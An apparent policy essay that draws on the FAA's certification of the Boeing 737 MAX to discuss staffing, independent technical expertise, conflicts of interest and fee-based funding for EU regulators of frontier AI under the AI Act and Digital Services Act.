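A regulator can have many specialists and still fail. Stein and colleagues estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 1,800 people doing audit work, mostly technical staff. Yet the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and one of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

By the same rough estimate, only about 226 of the 1,800 oversee manufacturers and the people and organisations that do certification work on the agency's behalf.

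The FAA delegates part of the certification of an aircraft to its manufacturer under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. There is a good case for this, because Boeing's engineers know a new design better than any official can, and the agency could hardly repeat all their work. After the 737 MAX crashes, an expert committee set up by the Transportation Secretary defended the system, warning that radical changes could "undermine the collaboration and expertise" on which certification depends, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

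A congressional investigation was much more critical. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but they interviewed officials and engineers and received about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, but the committee thought this made matters worse, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

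Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that the investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Hiring more engineers would not have solved that problem, because the FAA already employed people who had reached the right conclusions but lacked the authority to make the agency act on them.

The FAA also seems to have had nobody with a full picture of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes. According to House findings quoted by Good Morning America, the agency scrutinised MCAS less because Boeing had not classified it as critical to safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the oversight of MCAS as fragmented and says Boeing made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. A software engineer could have understood the code,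 and a specialist in pilot behaviour could have questioned the response times, but the danger became clear only when someone considered the two together.

AI regulators face a similar risk. A provider's own list of systemic risks largely determines where a reviewer looks first. A biologist and a security engineer who read separate chapters of a Model Report may also both miss a danger that arises from the combination of their subjects.

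A Senate Commerce Committee document describes an engineer named Kucera who had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

An AI company's evaluators can face the same conflict if they also help train the model. But under the AI Act they act only for the company, and the AI Office can treat their results as the company's claims. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could be in a position closer to Kucera's if a regulator relied on their findings while the company controlled their work.

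Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, such as the importance of MCAS, which had been hidden. It also gives the FAA a say over which company employees may act on its behalf. The Act did not end the pressure on engineers. The Senate Commerce Committee records that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was still investigating undue pressure under the delegation programme.

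Frontier AI differs most from aviation in its speed of change. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the plane's twelfth derivative. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months. If an engineer's objection takes four months to reach a senior official, the company may have already replaced the model in question. An AI regulator therefore needs a faster way for its engineers to challenge their managers.

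The 737's long history did not protect it either. Small changes between approved versions can add up unnoticed, as they can between successive Claude models.

### A technical centre outside the legal team

The EU placed many of its technical experts for the Digital Services Act in a separate organisation, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) at the Joint Research Centre. ECAT helps DG CONNECT assess whether the algorithms of large platforms meet the Act's rules on managing risk. It is based in Seville, with staff in Brussels and Ispra, Italy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022).

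When ECAT launched, SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation* reported that it was supposed to have 30 to 40 people by the end of 2023. No current headcount is public. The Commission's payments to ECAT for work on the Digital Services Act are not a reliable guide to its size, because they fell from €7 million in 2024 to €1 million in 2025 without a published explanation. At the average cost of a contract agent, €1 million would pay for only about eight people, but the Joint Research Centre may cover other costs from its own budget, as it did at first.

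The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) lists the management of ECAT's work under "supervisory expertise", separately from legal support and case handling. This separation lets scientists keep working among other researchers and face less pressure to win a particular case. But lawyers who meet them only occasionally may ask for the wrong analysis, or ask too late. The AI Office's planned case teams should reduce that risk, because engineers and lawyers will work together from the start.

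Completed cases do not show which arrangement works better. In August 2024, the European Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the rewards programme in its TikTok Lite app legally binding. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) records this outcome and the €7 million paid to ECAT that year for support with investigations and enforcement policy, but does not connect the two. ECAT's scientists may have supplied the decisive analysis or played no part. The same uncertainty applies to the commitments AliExpress gave in 2025 and the €120 million fine on X.

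The Commission also buys expertise from other EU bodies. In 2025 it paid the EU Intellectual Property Office €5 million for advice on intellectual property risks on large platforms, according to the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The AI Office could make a similar agreement if it needs help with copyright.

### How supervisory fees pay for staff

Platforms pay for most of the enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs, including staff, software and outside experts, and divides them among the providers of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users. Euronews reports that no provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit from the previous year. The Commission may spend the money only on this supervision, and any surplus reduces a later bill.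 The fees charged in 2025 totalled €54.8 million.

Companies cannot choose a more lenient supervisor, so the fees they pay create less of a conflict of interest than an auditor's fee does. The fees also allow faster staff growth than the AI Office has managed with its share of the general EU budget. They paid for the equivalent of about 81 full-time employees in 2024 and 138 in 2025. The Commission wants 270 in 2027, nearly four times the staff of A2 and A3 when AI Act enforcement began.

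Fees have not made hiring faster, however. In 2025 the Commission recruited 80 people for this work, but later than planned, and spent €8.1 million less on staff than forecast. It also underspent in 2024 because recruitment took too long. The AI Office uses similar hiring procedures, so it would probably face the same delays even with a guaranteed income.

Fees have not produced a permanent team either. Contract agents accounted for 49 of the 57 full-time equivalents added between 2024 and 2025, while officials and temporary agents rose only from 31 to 34.

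Charging companies fees also creates legal work. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but provisionally kept their effects in place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). By March 2026, six companies had eleven cases pending over their fees. A regulator that adopts this system must employ lawyers to defend the fees that fund it as well as its other decisions.

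The same system would be harder to run for frontier AI because there are few developers. If the Commission wanted 100 contract agents for the AI Office, at its estimated 2027 cost of €135,293 each, and divided the €13.5 million equally among 12 providers, each would owe about €1.1 million. Under the cap of 0.05% of annual profit, a provider could be charged that much only if it made almost €2.3 billion a year. A developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its model, and most of the money would have to come from a few large companies with profits from other products.

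A fee based on revenue or on the computing power used in training would spread the cost more fairly, but the Office would still depend on very few payers. If the Commission ordered one of them to withdraw its models from the EU, the Commission might also lose much of the budget for its inspectors. It could avoid this conflict of interest by guaranteeing the Office's posts from the EU budget and using fees only to reimburse that budget.
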